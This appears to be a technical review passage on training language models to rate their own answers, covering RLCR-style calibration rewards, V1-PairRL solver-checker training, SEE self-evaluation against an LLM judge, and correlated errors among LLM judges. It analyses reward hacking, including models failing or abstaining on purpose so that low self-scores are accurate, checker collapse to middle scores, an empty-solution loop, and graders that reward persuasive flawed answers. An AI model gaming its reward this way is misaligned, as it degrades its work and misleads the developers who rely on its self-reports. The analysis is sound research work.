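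A hacked model can look excellent on standard calibration measures. On modified HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-3B had an ECE of 0.02, a Brier score of 0.04 and an AUROC of 0.97 with the unweighted logarithmic penalty, compared with 0.06, 0.20 and 0.75 with RLCR's formula. The first model answered fewer than one question in ten correctly, and its self-scores were accurate because most of its answers were certain to fail. Accuracy alone can also hide the problem, since gains on easy questions may outweigh deliberate failures on hard ones. In this case, the problem is visible in the average RLCR reward (accuracy minus the Brier score), which was 0.05 for the hacked model and 0.21 for the other.

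Some results fit the theory less well. Gemma hacked the doubled squared penalty but not the logarithmic one, even though the logarithmic formula has the higher break-even point. Qwen3-4B hacked neither on DeepMath-103K, where the logarithmic penalty gave the best accuracy. The correctness-only result there is a poor baseline, because more than half of the test outputs had an invalid format. Under a hackable formula, giving up can get a higher reward than trying, but whether a model learns to give up also depends on the model and the data.

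It is also debatable how much of this behaviour is bad. The datasets never list an abstention as the correct answer, so the grader marks every abstention wrong. But when both relevant paragraphs are missing, many users would prefer "not enough information" to a guess. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should abstain in such cases or guess with very low confidence. They also show how to encourage abstention deliberately by choosing a threshold q, then subtracting f(q) from the reward for right answers and g(q) from the reward for wrong ones.

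However, although the expected reward is lowest when the chance of success, p, equals q, abstaining still earns more than an honest attempt for some values of p above q. Applying the construction to RLCR's formula with q = 0.25 gives an expected reward of (p − 0.25)². Abstaining through a certain failure (p = 0) then earns 0.0625, and an honest attempt earns less than that until p reaches 0.5. A developer who wanted abstention only below 0.25 would end up encouraging it up to 0.5.

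### Erring towards high or low confidence

All non-hackable schemes reward the same ideal behaviour, but they penalise departures from it differently. Tan and colleagues measure how much expected reward a generator loses by stating a probability of c when the true probability is p. Under RLCR's formula the loss is (c − p)², so overstating and understating by the same amount lose the same reward.

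The schemes lie on a spectrum. The correctness-only reward is at the overconfident end and doesn't penalize a wrong self-score. Next is the Overconfidence-k family, which penalizes overstatement less than understatement and approaches correctness-only training as k grows. RLCR's formula is in the middle. On the other side, the Underconfidence-k family penalizes overstatement more than understatement and approaches the Brier-log hybrid as k grows.

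When the true chance is 0.5, Overconfidence-4 lowers the generator's expected reward by about 0.022 for stating 0.7 instead of 0.5, and by 0.032 for stating 0.3. RLCR's formula lowers it by 0.040 in both cases. The Brier-log hybrid lowers it by 0.055 for 0.7 and 0.032 for 0.3. These differences matter only while the generator's self-scores are imprecise, because a generator that knew its chances exactly would state 0.5 under all three formulas.

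In training, the choice of reward formula mattered most at the overconfident end of the range. On BigMath, Qwen2.5-3B's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 32 percentage points with correctness-only training, 18 points with Overconfidence-1000 and 4 points with Overconfidence-4. Across the rest of the range, average confidence stayed within about 4 points of accuracy, and the gaps did not closely follow the theoretical order.

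Non-hackable schemes mostly kept accuracy close to that of correctness-only training, but on DeepMath-103K the Brier-log hybrid reached only 26%, compared with 42% for correctness-only training, even though failing on purpose never increases the reward under the hybrid. One likely reason is that it gives very little reward for progress on hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the expected reward by 0.016, about half as much as under RLCR's formula. Tan and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that an initially overconfident model first learns to prefer its low-confidence answers, which are less often correct, and so has fewer correct answers to learn from.

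Weak incentives may also explain why models still sometimes abstain under non-hackable schemes. On hard questions in modified HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B abstained 27% of the time before training with RLCR's formula and 25% afterwards. The formula favours guessing over abstaining, but a guess with a 5% chance of success earns an average reward of only 0.0025.

Training can also get stuck on a bad self-score. In some runs of Qwen2.5-3B on modified HotpotQA, including one with RLCR's formula, average confidence stayed at about 0.1 for hundreds of steps while accuracy improved. The written analyses often indicated high confidence, but the stated score was 10. Tan and colleagues think the model was treating the 0 to 100 scale as 0 to 10, and that training reinforced the mistake because lower scores initially received more reward. The problem mostly disappeared when they repeated the runs. They reported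 results from the repeats, so the published accuracy and calibration figures don't reflect this failure, which can happen even with a sound formula.

### Forecasters who can influence the outcome

Confidence reward hacking is a case of an older problem in forecasting theory. Proper scoring rules assume that the forecaster can't affect the event, as a weather forecaster can't affect the rain. But a generator writes the answer whose success it predicts, so it can choose an answer whose success is easier to predict.

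An honest forecaster incurs no squared or logarithmic penalty when the outcome is certain, so one that can influence the outcome gains by pushing it towards certain success or certain failure. A generator can make failure certain on any question by writing nonsense, but it can seldom make success certain, which is why training on the penalty alone destroyed accuracy. With a large enough quality reward, the expected reward rises all the way from p = 0 to p = 1, as the best-effort condition requires.

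Several papers on forecasting and decision-making address the same incentive:

- *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) warns that a model which both generates possible actions and predicts their results would learn to generate predictable actions instead of desirable ones. Its remedy is zero-sum competition between several predictors. If each earns only the amount by which it beats its rivals, an easier event helps them all equally and none of them gains.
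- *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) considers forecasters who manipulate a group decision to earn more for their predictions. It uses importance weighting, a technique from Chen and colleagues (2011), to make the expected prediction reward independent of how the group chooses, provided that every alternative has some chance of selection.
- *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) deals with performative predictions, where the forecast itself affects the outcome. It cites an earlier paper by Shi, Conitzer and Guo on prediction mechanisms that don't encourage undesirable actions.

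These remedies don't carry over directly. Importance weighting removes the gain from influencing which alternative is chosen, but a generator writes the alternatives itself. The performative case most closely resembles this one when the generator gives its self-score before its answer, because it can then make the answer fit the score. The model that Li and colleagues trained on agreement alone did this when it declined to solve a problem.

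Rewarding the answer tokens and self-score tokens separately, as Ma and colleagues do, also removes the incentive to give a wrong answer. The three conditions therefore matter most when one reward covers the whole output, as it did in these experiments.

### What the guarantees assume about the grader

Like RLCR's theorem, these results depend only on the chance that an answer passes, so they hold for any fixed pass-or-fail grader, accurate or not. Under a non-hackable scheme, an answer more likely to pass gets a higher average reward, and failing on purpose never helps. But the best self-score equals the chance of being right only if the grader is correct, and only then does "best effort" mean trying to be right. Suppose a grader accepts a persuasive but flawed answer 90% of the time and a sound but clumsy one 80% of the time. RLCR's formula, though non-hackable in the technical sense, gives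 an average reward of 0.81 for the flawed answer and 0.64 for the sound one, so it rewards the generator for choosing the flawed answer.

Grading errors can also change which questions a hackable scheme rewards a generator for abandoning. With the doubled squared penalty, an answer with a 55% chance of being correct is worth attempting if the grader is accurate. If the grader randomly rejects one correct answer in ten, the chance of passing falls to 49.5%, and giving up has a slightly higher expected reward. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that grading noise may bias self-scores. Their grader for HotpotQA accepts an answer when a measure of word overlap with the stored text exceeds 0.7, so it can accept wrong answers or reject correct ones.

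The guarantees also cover only complete passes and failures, so partial credit needs a separate analysis. They apply to one fixed grader at a time, such as a stored answer key. A grader that is also being trained may accept an answer one week and reject it the next, which changes the best self-score for that answer.

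## One model trained as both solver and checker (V1)

A generator can score its answers in a separate call, with the finished answer in the prompt. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains one model this way on programming problems. The model writes programs as a solver, then reads two of them and scores both as a checker. The reward for both roles comes from test cases and never depends on the model's own verdict. In *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the model can raise its reward by judging itself more leniently.

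### Score saturation

The checker is meant to pick the best of many attempts. The simplest method is to rate each program separately from 1 to 10 and take the one with the highest rating. Singh and colleagues found that these ratings often bunch at the top of the scale, a problem they call score saturation. In one example, only 4 of 16 programs were correct, but the small open model Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave 12 of the 16 a rating of 10, including at least eight wrong ones. The program it selected was too slow on large inputs. In another example, the only correct program got 8 and a wrong one got 10.

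Their alternative puts two programs in one prompt and has the model rate both. A tournament then matches programs with similar records and ranks them by their share of wins, giving more weight to wins by a wide margin. This requires no extra training. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, it raised the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS-20B from 66.1% with single ratings to 73.3%. Rating pairs took more calls, but it still did better when both methods used the same number. With 64 calls for writing and checking together, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 33% on programming benchmarks with single ratings and 45% with pairs.

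Comparing programs in pairs has its own weaknesses. For one bug in the Django web framework, the model chose a short, correct patch when it rated patches one at a time, but preferred an elaborate patch that broke other behaviour when it compared them. A program's rating may also depend on the program it is paired with, which makes the rating harder to read as a probability of being correct.

### The objective and the checker's reward

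The training method, V1-PairRL, maximises

J = J_Gen + λ × J_PairVerif

J_Gen is the solver's objective and J_PairVerif is the checker's. The weight λ is 1. A program earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. For the checker, let v be a program's rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let y be 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. Each rating earns

- 1 − |v − y| if v is within 0.2 of y
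- 0 otherwise

The checker's reward is the average of what it earns on the two programs. If ratings from 1 to 10 are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, only ratings of 1, 2, 9 and 10 can earn anything. Suppose the checker gives a correct program 9 and a wrong one 3. The 9 earns 0.89 and the 3 earns nothing, for a reward of 0.44. Rating the wrong program 2 instead would double the reward.

In *Putting the Value Back in RL*, Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025) had already trained one model both to reason and to check solutions. V1-PairRL adds pairwise checking, with pairs drawn from the programs the model has just written. The checker's reward applies to the text of its judgement. The programs are part of its prompt, so this reward doesn't directly make any program more or less probable.

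### The "safe bet" collapse

Singh and colleagues report that without the 0.2 threshold, the checker learns to give every program a middle score such as 0.5. Such a score is never badly wrong, but it doesn't show which program is better. With the threshold, the checker gets no reward for it.

Their explanation is incomplete. The natural formula without a threshold is 1 − |v − y|, the linear reward that favours rounding to 0 or 1. Even for a program with a 50% chance of passing, a middle score only ties with the others, so it is never strictly best. A middle score is less risky, but the training maximises only the average reward.

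The table shows average rewards for a program with a 60% chance of passing. The last column uses a squared penalty, 1 − (v − y)², for comparison.

| Checker's score | Linear, no threshold | Linear, with threshold | Squared, no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With a squared penalty, a checker that can barely tell good programs from bad does well by giving scores near the middle. This could explain the reported collapse, but neither the paper nor its appendix gives the formula without the threshold.

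The way the model learns could also cause the collapse under the linear formula. Suppose the checker starts by rating nearly everything 10 (a score of 1), and only 30% of the programs pass. It earns 0.3 on average, whereas scores of 0.5 would earn 0.5 and scores of 0 would earn 0.7. If the checker sometimes tries a middle score but hardly ever a low one, training will reinforce the middle score. Once it gives 0.5 to everything, its reward is always 0.5, so every advantage is zero and training no longer moves it away from that score.

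The threshold would help in either case. For the program in the table, raising the score from 0.5 to 1 increases the reward by 0.60 with the threshold, compared with 0.10 without it. The drawback is that the checker's ratings can no longer express doubt. A rating of 10 gets the highest expected reward whether a program has a 60% or a 99% chance of passing, so the reward itself encourages saturation. This is less of a problem for pairs, because when exactly one program is correct, the two chances add up to 1 and the best ratings are a 10 and a 1.

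The appendix reports a different symptom for the version of the method that rates programs singly: removing the threshold makes the model worse at writing programs. Singh and colleagues repeat this claim for the paired version in their ICML 2026 slides. Since the solver's reward depends only on the tests, middle scores would have to do this damage through the parameters that the two roles share. Perhaps a checker that always answers 0.5 stops reasoning about code, and the model then stops reasoning when it writes code too. Neither the paper nor the slides include a training curve, an accuracy figure or a distribution of scores for this collapse.

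### The "empty solution" loop

The other collapse involves pairs in which both programs are wrong. According to Singh and colleagues, training the checker on such pairs can lead the solver to make the checker's task easier by writing empty or trivially wrong programs, which the checker rejects for a high reward.

This resembles failing on purpose to make a self-score accurate, but the incentive is different when each role has its own reward. The solver earns nothing for an empty program, which fails the tests, and the checker's reward isn't applied to the program's tokens. Making programs easier to judge would still increase the combined objective J, because the solver determines which pairs the checker sees. However, the training procedure treats those programs as fixed when it updates the checker, so it doesn't optimize J by making them easier to judge.

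The loop must therefore work through the shared parameters too. One possible mechanism starts when every attempt at a problem fails. V1-PairRL samples four programs per problem. If all four fail, their rewards are equal and the solver's advantages are all zero. The checker can still train on pairs of these programs, so only its updates affect the model. Those updates reinforce low ratings and may harm the model's programming as a side effect. As more attempts fail, the solver gets less useful training and the checker gets more pairs of wrong programs, even though nothing in this process rewards a bad program.

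Too many positive or negative examples may be enough to start such a loop. *CoVerRL* (2026), which trains a generator and verifier together without an answer key, found that its verifier collapsed unless it was trained on a balance of positive and negative examples. The paper's explanation is that solutions that reach the majority answer tend to use similar reasoning, while wrong solutions vary widely.

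To fix this, V1-PairRL trains the checker only on pairs with at least one correct program, so a problem with four failures contributes nothing to the checker's training. The rule still allows easy judgements, such as a correct program paired with an empty one. Its main effect is probably to shift the data toward correct programs. With two correct programs out of four, five of the six possible pairs remain, and 60% of the programs in them are correct. With three correct out of four, the share is 75%.

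A checker that rated everything 10 would earn 0.60 and 0.75 on those problems without examining the code. Under the rule, the checker also never trains on a pair in which both programs deserve low ratings, so it may learn to expect a correct program in every pair, even on problems where all of its attempts are wrong. This does no harm when the task is to choose one program, because every choice would be wrong anyway. It would matter to a user who wanted to use the ratings to decide when to reject every program. Singh and colleagues don't measure this effect, and they give no figures for the empty-solution loop.

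### Results on programming problems

Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 150 steps on a set of 24,000 programming problems. For each problem, V1-PairRL used four programs and four judgements. The ordinary training run used eight programs and no judgements, and running it for more steps with fewer programs didn't improve it. A third model, V1-PointRL, learned to rate programs one at a time with the same threshold.

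On LiveCodeBench-v5, a collection of recent contest problems, V1-PairRL chose a correct program from 16 attempts on 53.9% of problems, compared with 47.4% for V1-PointRL. The table gives V1-PairRL's lead in percentage points on three benchmarks. The middle comparison, from slides by Singh and colleagues, uses the same tournament for both models.

| Benchmark | Number of problems | Lead over V1-PointRL, best of 16 | Lead over ordinary training, best of 16 | Lead over ordinary training, first attempt |
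|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench-v5 | 279 | 6.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| LiveCodeBench-v6 | 131 | 6.8 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| CodeContests | 165 | 7.3 | 8.9 | 8.7 |

The last two columns are nearly the same. V1-PairRL writes better programs than the ordinary model, and its lead hardly changes when both models use the tournament. Most of the improvement over ordinary training could therefore come from better programs. Its checking may also be better, since a gain in first attempts needn't produce an equal gain after selection. Some of the differences are also small. The 1.9-point difference on LiveCodeBench-v6 is two or three problems.

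The lead over V1-PointRL is harder to interpret because the two models differ in both training and selection. V1-PairRL made 32 comparisons for these results, while V1-PointRL rated each of the 16 programs once, though V1-PairRL also led when it made only 16. On CodeContests, V1-PairRL's first attempts were about 6 points better than V1-PointRL's, which could account for most of the 7.3-point lead. The threshold may also have put V1-PointRL at a disadvantage, because it encourages a rating of 10 for any program more likely right than wrong.

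Training the checker on fresh programs, rather than on programs the model wrote before training began, seems to help. On their project page, Singh and colleagues report that fresh programs improved selection by 5.2 points on LiveCodeBench-v5, 4.2 on LiveCodeBench-v6 and 6.1 on CodeContests. As the solver improves, its mistakes change, and a checker trained on old mistakes may miss the new ones. The abstract of the later conference version of *V1* claims gains of 3.8 to 10 points over ordinary training and single-rating training, on a wider range of tasks that includes mathematics.

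All these figures count a program as correct if it passes the benchmark's tests. The training tests limit what the checker can learn, as the stored answers do in RLCR. If no test covers a bug, the solver and the checker can both earn full reward despite it.

### Rewarding only the checking

If updates to the checker can harm the solver through shared parameters, they might also help it. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested this on mathematics in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (February 2026). Their model solves problems, a program marks the answers against a key, and the model then judges whether each answer is correct. In the main experiment, only the judgements earn a reward.

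They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 for 1,000 steps under several schemes. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model size | Solving only | Checking only | Both in every step | Alternating phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2% | 21.7% | 21.1% | 22.7% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 28.5% | 29.4% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 37.2% | 40.3% |

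Rewarding only the checking worked about as well on average as rewarding only the solving, but some results differed widely. The 7-billion-parameter model did better on MATH500 after training on checking (74.7% against 70.9%) but much worse on AIME 2025 (11.7% against 18.1%). Training on solving may also have been a weak baseline for the smallest model, since it helped that model only slightly. With voting among 32 samples, the model's MATH500 score was 52.2% before training, 54.2% after training on solving and 55.2% after training on checking.

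Training on checking also led to shorter solutions. The largest model's solutions averaged 1,152 tokens, compared with 4,458 after training on solving. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to notice mistakes and correct them early. To test this, they inserted errors into partly finished solutions and had the models continue. The model trained on checking recovered more often than either the untrained model or the one trained on solving.

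Learning to solve improved checking less, at least in the smaller models. On solutions written by another model, the 1.5-billion-parameter version judged 45.6% correctly before training, 46.0% after training on solving and 62.3% after training on checking. At 7 billion parameters, the two kinds of training produced almost equal accuracy, at 68.8% and 69.5%. The experiments include no larger models.

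The model didn't drift into the trivial answers of the empty-solution loop, even though it got no reward for correct answers and only the checker's updates shaped the solver. Li and colleagues trained a model on agreement alone, with its self-score and answer in one output, and that model stopped answering. The contrast suggests that keeping the checker's reward away from the answer's tokens removes much of the danger. But Chen and colleagues also discarded problems on which every answer was wrong, and kept equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers in each batch. These steps closely resemble V1-PairRL's pairing rule, and the equal numbers also mean that a checker that always gives the same verdict can earn at most half the available reward. Without a run that leaves these steps out, it isn't clear whether the separate rewards or the selection of examples kept the training stable.

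## Predicting the scores of an LLM judge (Self-Evaluation Elicitation)

Many requests to a language model, such as those for advice, summaries or stories, have no correct answer to check a response against, so developers often have a second model, an LLM judge, rate the response. In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues trained small models to predict such ratings of their own responses. They named their method Self-Evaluation Elicitation (SEE) because they think a model can already anticipate a judge's scores before this training, and that the training mainly brings out the ability. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so the models' self-scores were trained to match another model's opinion.

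### Two training phases

The scores cover five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. These attributes come from *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia, 2024), a dataset of responses scored by people. The generator writes an answer, then predicts the judge's scores as five whole numbers from 0 to 9. The judge rates the answer on the same attributes without seeing the predictions. If HelpSteer2 has human scores for other responses to the same prompt, the judge gets those as reference points.

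In the first phase, GRPO trains the whole output on the reward

R = 0.7 × q + 0.3 × (1 − m/9)²

Here q is the judge's average score for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, divided by 9. m is the average gap between the self-scores and the judge's scores over all five attributes. Complexity and verbosity affect only m, because more of either isn't necessarily better. A missing or malformed block gets a reward of −1, however good the answer is.

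Under this formula, failing on purpose rarely gets a higher reward than an honest attempt. If the judge gave a nonsense answer 0 for everything and the generator predicted this exactly, the reward would be 0.3. The untrained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with four billion parameters, had typical values of 0.64 for q and 0.63 for the squared term, which give a reward of 0.64. If the squared term stayed at 0.63, an honest attempt would get less than 0.3 only if q fell below 0.16.

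The second phase is supervised. A program takes the model's own recent responses, replaces the self-scores with the judge's actual scores, and trains the model to reproduce the judge's scores. A mask restricts the training loss to the score tokens, excluding the answer. This training gives the model the correct score for each attribute, whereas the reward reflects only the quality of the whole output. Most responses get middling scores, so the program selects examples evenly across attributes and score bands to include more of the rare high and low scores.

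The two phases alternate 15 times. Each cycle has ten steps of reinforcement learning and one pass through up to 400 responses. Repetition matters because the first phase changes the answers, and self-scores learned on old answers may not suit the new ones.

### What the exponent rewards

Suppose the judge is equally likely to grade an answer 2 or 8 on one attribute. The table shows the average reward for several self-scores under SEE's formula and two alternatives. In the formulas, d is the gap between the self-score and the grade.

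| Self-score | Linear, 1 − d/9 | SEE, (1 − d/9)² | Squared penalty, 1 − (d/9)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.89 |

A self-score of 5, the average grade, is the best choice under the squared penalty but the worst in the table under SEE's formula. With SEE's formula, the generator does better by giving itself a 2 or an 8.

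The exponent lowers the reward for any given gap, but each further point of error reduces the reward by less than the one before. The first point reduces it by 0.21 and the ninth by only 0.01. A generator that risks being far off anyway therefore loses little by being slightly further off. This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' claim that the exponent puts more pressure on large disagreements. The formula does support their other stated aim, which is to stop self-scores from settling in the middle of the scale.

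The effect is weaker in training than in this example because the formula averages the gaps over five attributes before squaring. If each attribute's score were independently 2 or 8, stating 2 for all five would earn 0.47 on average, compared with 0.44 for stating 5. The effect is stronger when attributes rise and fall together, as helpfulness and correctness do in the human scores of HelpSteer2, where their correlation is 0.94.

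A self-score of 8 for correctness thus means that the judge will probably give an 8, not that the answer has an 80% chance of being right. A generator that assigns similar probabilities to 2 and 8 may write the same 8 as one that assigns nearly all the probability to 8, but a system that defers doubtful answers needs to distinguish these cases.

By contrast, the loss in the supervised phase is smallest when the probabilities the model gives to the ten score digits match how often the judge would give each score. A model that can't tell whether the judge will give a 2 or an 8 should therefore put about half its probability on each. A developer with access to those probabilities could see that uncertainty, or calculate an expected grade, even though the written self-score is a single number.

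### Results with the training judge

Zhang and colleagues measure calibration to the judge with the squared term from the reward. This agreement score ranges from 0 to 1, and they report it only for responses with a valid score block.

The main baseline, Adapted RLCR, uses the same reward as SEE but has no supervised phase. It has neither an answer key nor a proper scoring rule, so it doesn't test RLCR itself. The table shows both methods and three partial versions of SEE, all starting from Qwen3-4B-Base. WildBench is a collection of difficult requests from real users.

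| Version | Quality, HelpSteer2 | Agreement, HelpSteer2 | Quality, WildBench | Agreement, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with a few examples in the prompt | 0.644 | 0.632 | 0.560 | 0.504 |
| Adapted RLCR | 0.662 | 0.675 | 0.561 | 0.541 |
| SEE without reinforcement learning | 0.642 | 0.696 | 0.464 | 0.601 |
| SEE without the mask | 0.652 | 0.674 | 0.499 | 0.579 |
| SEE with random selection of responses | 0.688 | 0.707 | 0.562 | 0.589 |
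| Full SEE | 0.704 | 0.731 | 0.567 | 0.609 |

On HelpSteer2, the improvement from 0.632 to 0.731 means that the average error in the self-scores fell from about 1.8 points to about 1.3. SEE also had the best agreement on two other benchmarks of open-ended requests, AlpacaEval 2.0 (0.746, up from 0.702 before training) and Arena-Hard (0.609, up from 0.517).

SEE used 160 different prompts and Adapted RLCR used about 5,000, but the gap is smaller when measured by how many responses the judge rated. SEE went through its prompts 15 times and wrote eight responses to each prompt every time, so the judge rated up to 19,200 responses. The same calculation gives about 80,000 for Adapted RLCR. The supervised phase seems to be why SEE needed only about a quarter as many ratings.

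The supervised phase accounts for most of the improvement in agreement. Without reinforcement learning, SEE achieved about two thirds of its gain on HelpSteer2 and more than nine tenths on WildBench and Arena-Hard, but only a quarter on AlpacaEval. It beat Adapted RLCR on every benchmark except AlpacaEval, where the two were nearly equal. When the judge's scores are available for training, teaching the model to copy them works better than rewarding it for coming close to them.

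The mask doesn't fully protect the answers. With the supervised phase alone, quality on WildBench fell from 0.560 to 0.464, below the untrained model, even though the loss covered only score tokens. Quality also fell on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, by 0.10 and 0.08, probably because the answers and the self-scores depend on the same parameters. But when the judge compared answers side by side, it preferred the new answers 47% to 50% of the time on these three benchmarks, so the answers may have changed less than the ratings suggest. In the full method, reinforcement learning makes up for the drop in quality.

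Each result comes from a single training run. A second run of SEE, with a larger batch size to match Adapted RLCR, changed the reported figures by up to 0.022. That change is roughly as large as the benefit from selecting responses evenly, so the benefit could be noise. The change is also much larger than SEE's quality advantage over Adapted RLCR outside HelpSteer2, which was 0.003 to 0.006. SEE's agreement advantage is more secure, at 0.030 to 0.068 in the main comparison and 0.025 to 0.047 with matched batch sizes.

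### How much a constant guess would earn

The untrained Qwen model's agreement score of 0.504 on WildBench is hardly better than chance, although Zhang and colleagues argue that the untrained model already predicts the judge "well above chance". If most of the judge's scores lie between 2 and 7, a model that picks every number at random has an agreement score of roughly 0.45 to 0.5.

A tougher comparison is a model that states the same five numbers every time. Human scores in HelpSteer2 run from 0 to 4, and Wang and colleagues report standard deviations of 1.27 for both helpfulness and correctness and between 0.65 and 0.76 for the other attributes. The judge's instructions double these scores to fit its longer scale. If GPT-5.4's scores had the same spread as the doubled human ones, always stating the rounded average for each attribute would give an average error of at most 1.9 points and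 an agreement score of at least about 0.63, which is the untrained model's result on HelpSteer2. This comparison is only approximate because the judge's real scores may have a different spread and the SEE paper gives no constant-guess baseline.

The paper's other evidence for a latent ability has a similar problem. On HelpSteer2, the judge's score was among the model's five most probable score digits 77% of the time before training and 88% after SEE. The paper gives the chance level as 50%, based on picking five of the ten digits at random. But always picking the judge's five most common scores would include the right one at least half the time, and probably much more often.

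SEE probably teaches the model more than the judge's average scores. The model's self-scores agreed with the judge's across the whole score range, while a constant guess would fit only the scores near it. In two published examples, the untrained model gave itself the same five scores: 8, 8, 8, 2 and 2. One of its answers wrongly described the AK-47 as a bullpup rifle (one with its magazine behind the trigger), and the judge gave it 2 for helpfulness and 1 for correctness. After SEE, the model described the rifle correctly and gave itself 8 for both, close to the judge's 8 and 9. For a mediocre answer about a crashing flashcard program, it gave itself 5 for both, and the judge gave 5 and 4. Two selected examples can't establish how reliably the self-scores follow the judge's. A rank correlation would help, but the paper doesn't report one.

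### Other models and other judges

The same procedure worked on Llama-3-8B-Base. Its agreement on HelpSteer2 rose from 0.501 to 0.597 with Adapted RLCR and 0.749 with SEE. The ordering was the same on the other three benchmarks, though agreement was lower, at 0.51 to 0.68 after SEE. On HelpSteer2, Llama started near random guessing, well behind Qwen, and finished slightly ahead. This seems at odds with the idea that training only brings out what a model already has, and Llama may well have learned something new about the judge.

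To check whether the models had learned one judge's habits, Zhang and colleagues also had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rate the same outputs. The table shows the Qwen model's agreement with each judge.

| Judge and benchmark | Untrained | Adapted RLCR | SEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, HelpSteer2 | 0.632 | 0.675 | 0.731 |
| Claude, HelpSteer2 | 0.585 | 0.621 | 0.670 |
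| Gemini, HelpSteer2 | 0.651 | 0.670 | 0.709 |
| GPT-5.4, WildBench | 0.504 | 0.541 | 0.609 |
| Claude, WildBench | 0.430 | 0.500 | 0.564 |
| Gemini, WildBench | 0.524 | 0.560 | 0.620 |

The ordering held for both judges on all four benchmarks, and for Llama too. On WildBench, the gain was larger with Claude than with GPT-5.4, the training judge. This is good evidence that the model trained with SEE didn't just learn GPT-5.4's quirks.

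The paper concludes that SEE elicits "a transferable notion of quality", but the result would look much the same if the model had merely learned to give itself lower scores. The untrained model often overrates its answers, so lowering its self-scores would bring them closer to any strict judge's. A useful control would assign GPT-5.4's average scores to every answer and measure how well they agree with Claude's and Gemini's scores. Another possibility is that the model learned preferences the three judges share, including their mistakes.

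### Judges that make the same mistakes

Agreement among several judges is strong evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

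Recent judges show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known labels. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time. However, the average correlation between their errors was 0.56 (0 would mean that they erred independently), and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent judges is

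n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With three judges and a correlation of 0.56, the formula gives 1.4. This measures how much independent information the votes contain, not how often a majority vote is right. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference to the correlation, which averaged 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

Larger panels have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human labels per item. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they matched the human majority 91% of the time, but independent judges of the same accuracy would have matched it almost every time. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used similar tasks to test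 how well a panel of 32 judges reproduces the spread of human opinion, and found that it did about as well as two to four people.

Judges may also favour answers from models like themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after accounting for accuracy. In SEE, training on GPT-5.4's ratings could make a small model resemble the large ones, which might lead Claude and Gemini to rate it more highly, but nobody has tested this.

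*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence, because it compared automated judges with the human scores for 90 responses from HelpSteer2 itself. It measured agreement with a weighted kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three language models and a specialised classifier had an average kappa of 0.66 with one another, but only 0.31 with the human scores. A constant guess matched the human score exactly 60% of the time, while the three language models matched it 39% to 55% of the time.

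These results may make SEE look worse than it is. The language models were cheap, fast versions, and their instructions paraphrased the HelpSteer2 rating scale. They also saw no responses with human scores, whereas GPT-5.4 saw them where they were available. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that noise in the human scores, or rating conventions missing from the instructions, could explain part of the gap. Still, judges can clearly agree with each other on this kind of task without agreeing with people.

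How well LLM judges match people depends on what they rate. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in many languages, LLM judges' scores correlated at about 0.83 with each other and 0.65 with human scores. The judge in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had the more concrete task of deciding whether a response broke a specific rule, and its kappa with a human was 0.71, close to the 0.76 between two humans. SEE's broad attributes, such as overall helpfulness, leave more room for a shared bias than a yes-or-no rule does.

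### What human grading would add

An inexpensive check would be to have the judge, GPT-5.4, rate the roughly one thousand responses in HelpSteer2's validation set without seeing their human scores, then measure how far its scores are from the human ones on average. SEE's self-scores could then differ from human scores, on average, by at most that distance plus their own average gap from the judge, which is about 1.3 points.

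People would also have to rate the trained models' own answers, particularly those where human ratings differ from the judge's. If SEE has taught the model about quality, its self-scores on these answers should move towards the human scores, or at least not away from them. If SEE has taught it to imitate the judge, its self-scores should move towards the judge's mistaken scores. The existing results can't distinguish these cases, because every evaluator was a language model. The judge may also give some answers high scores for being persuasive, and a model that predicts those scores would look well calibrated.

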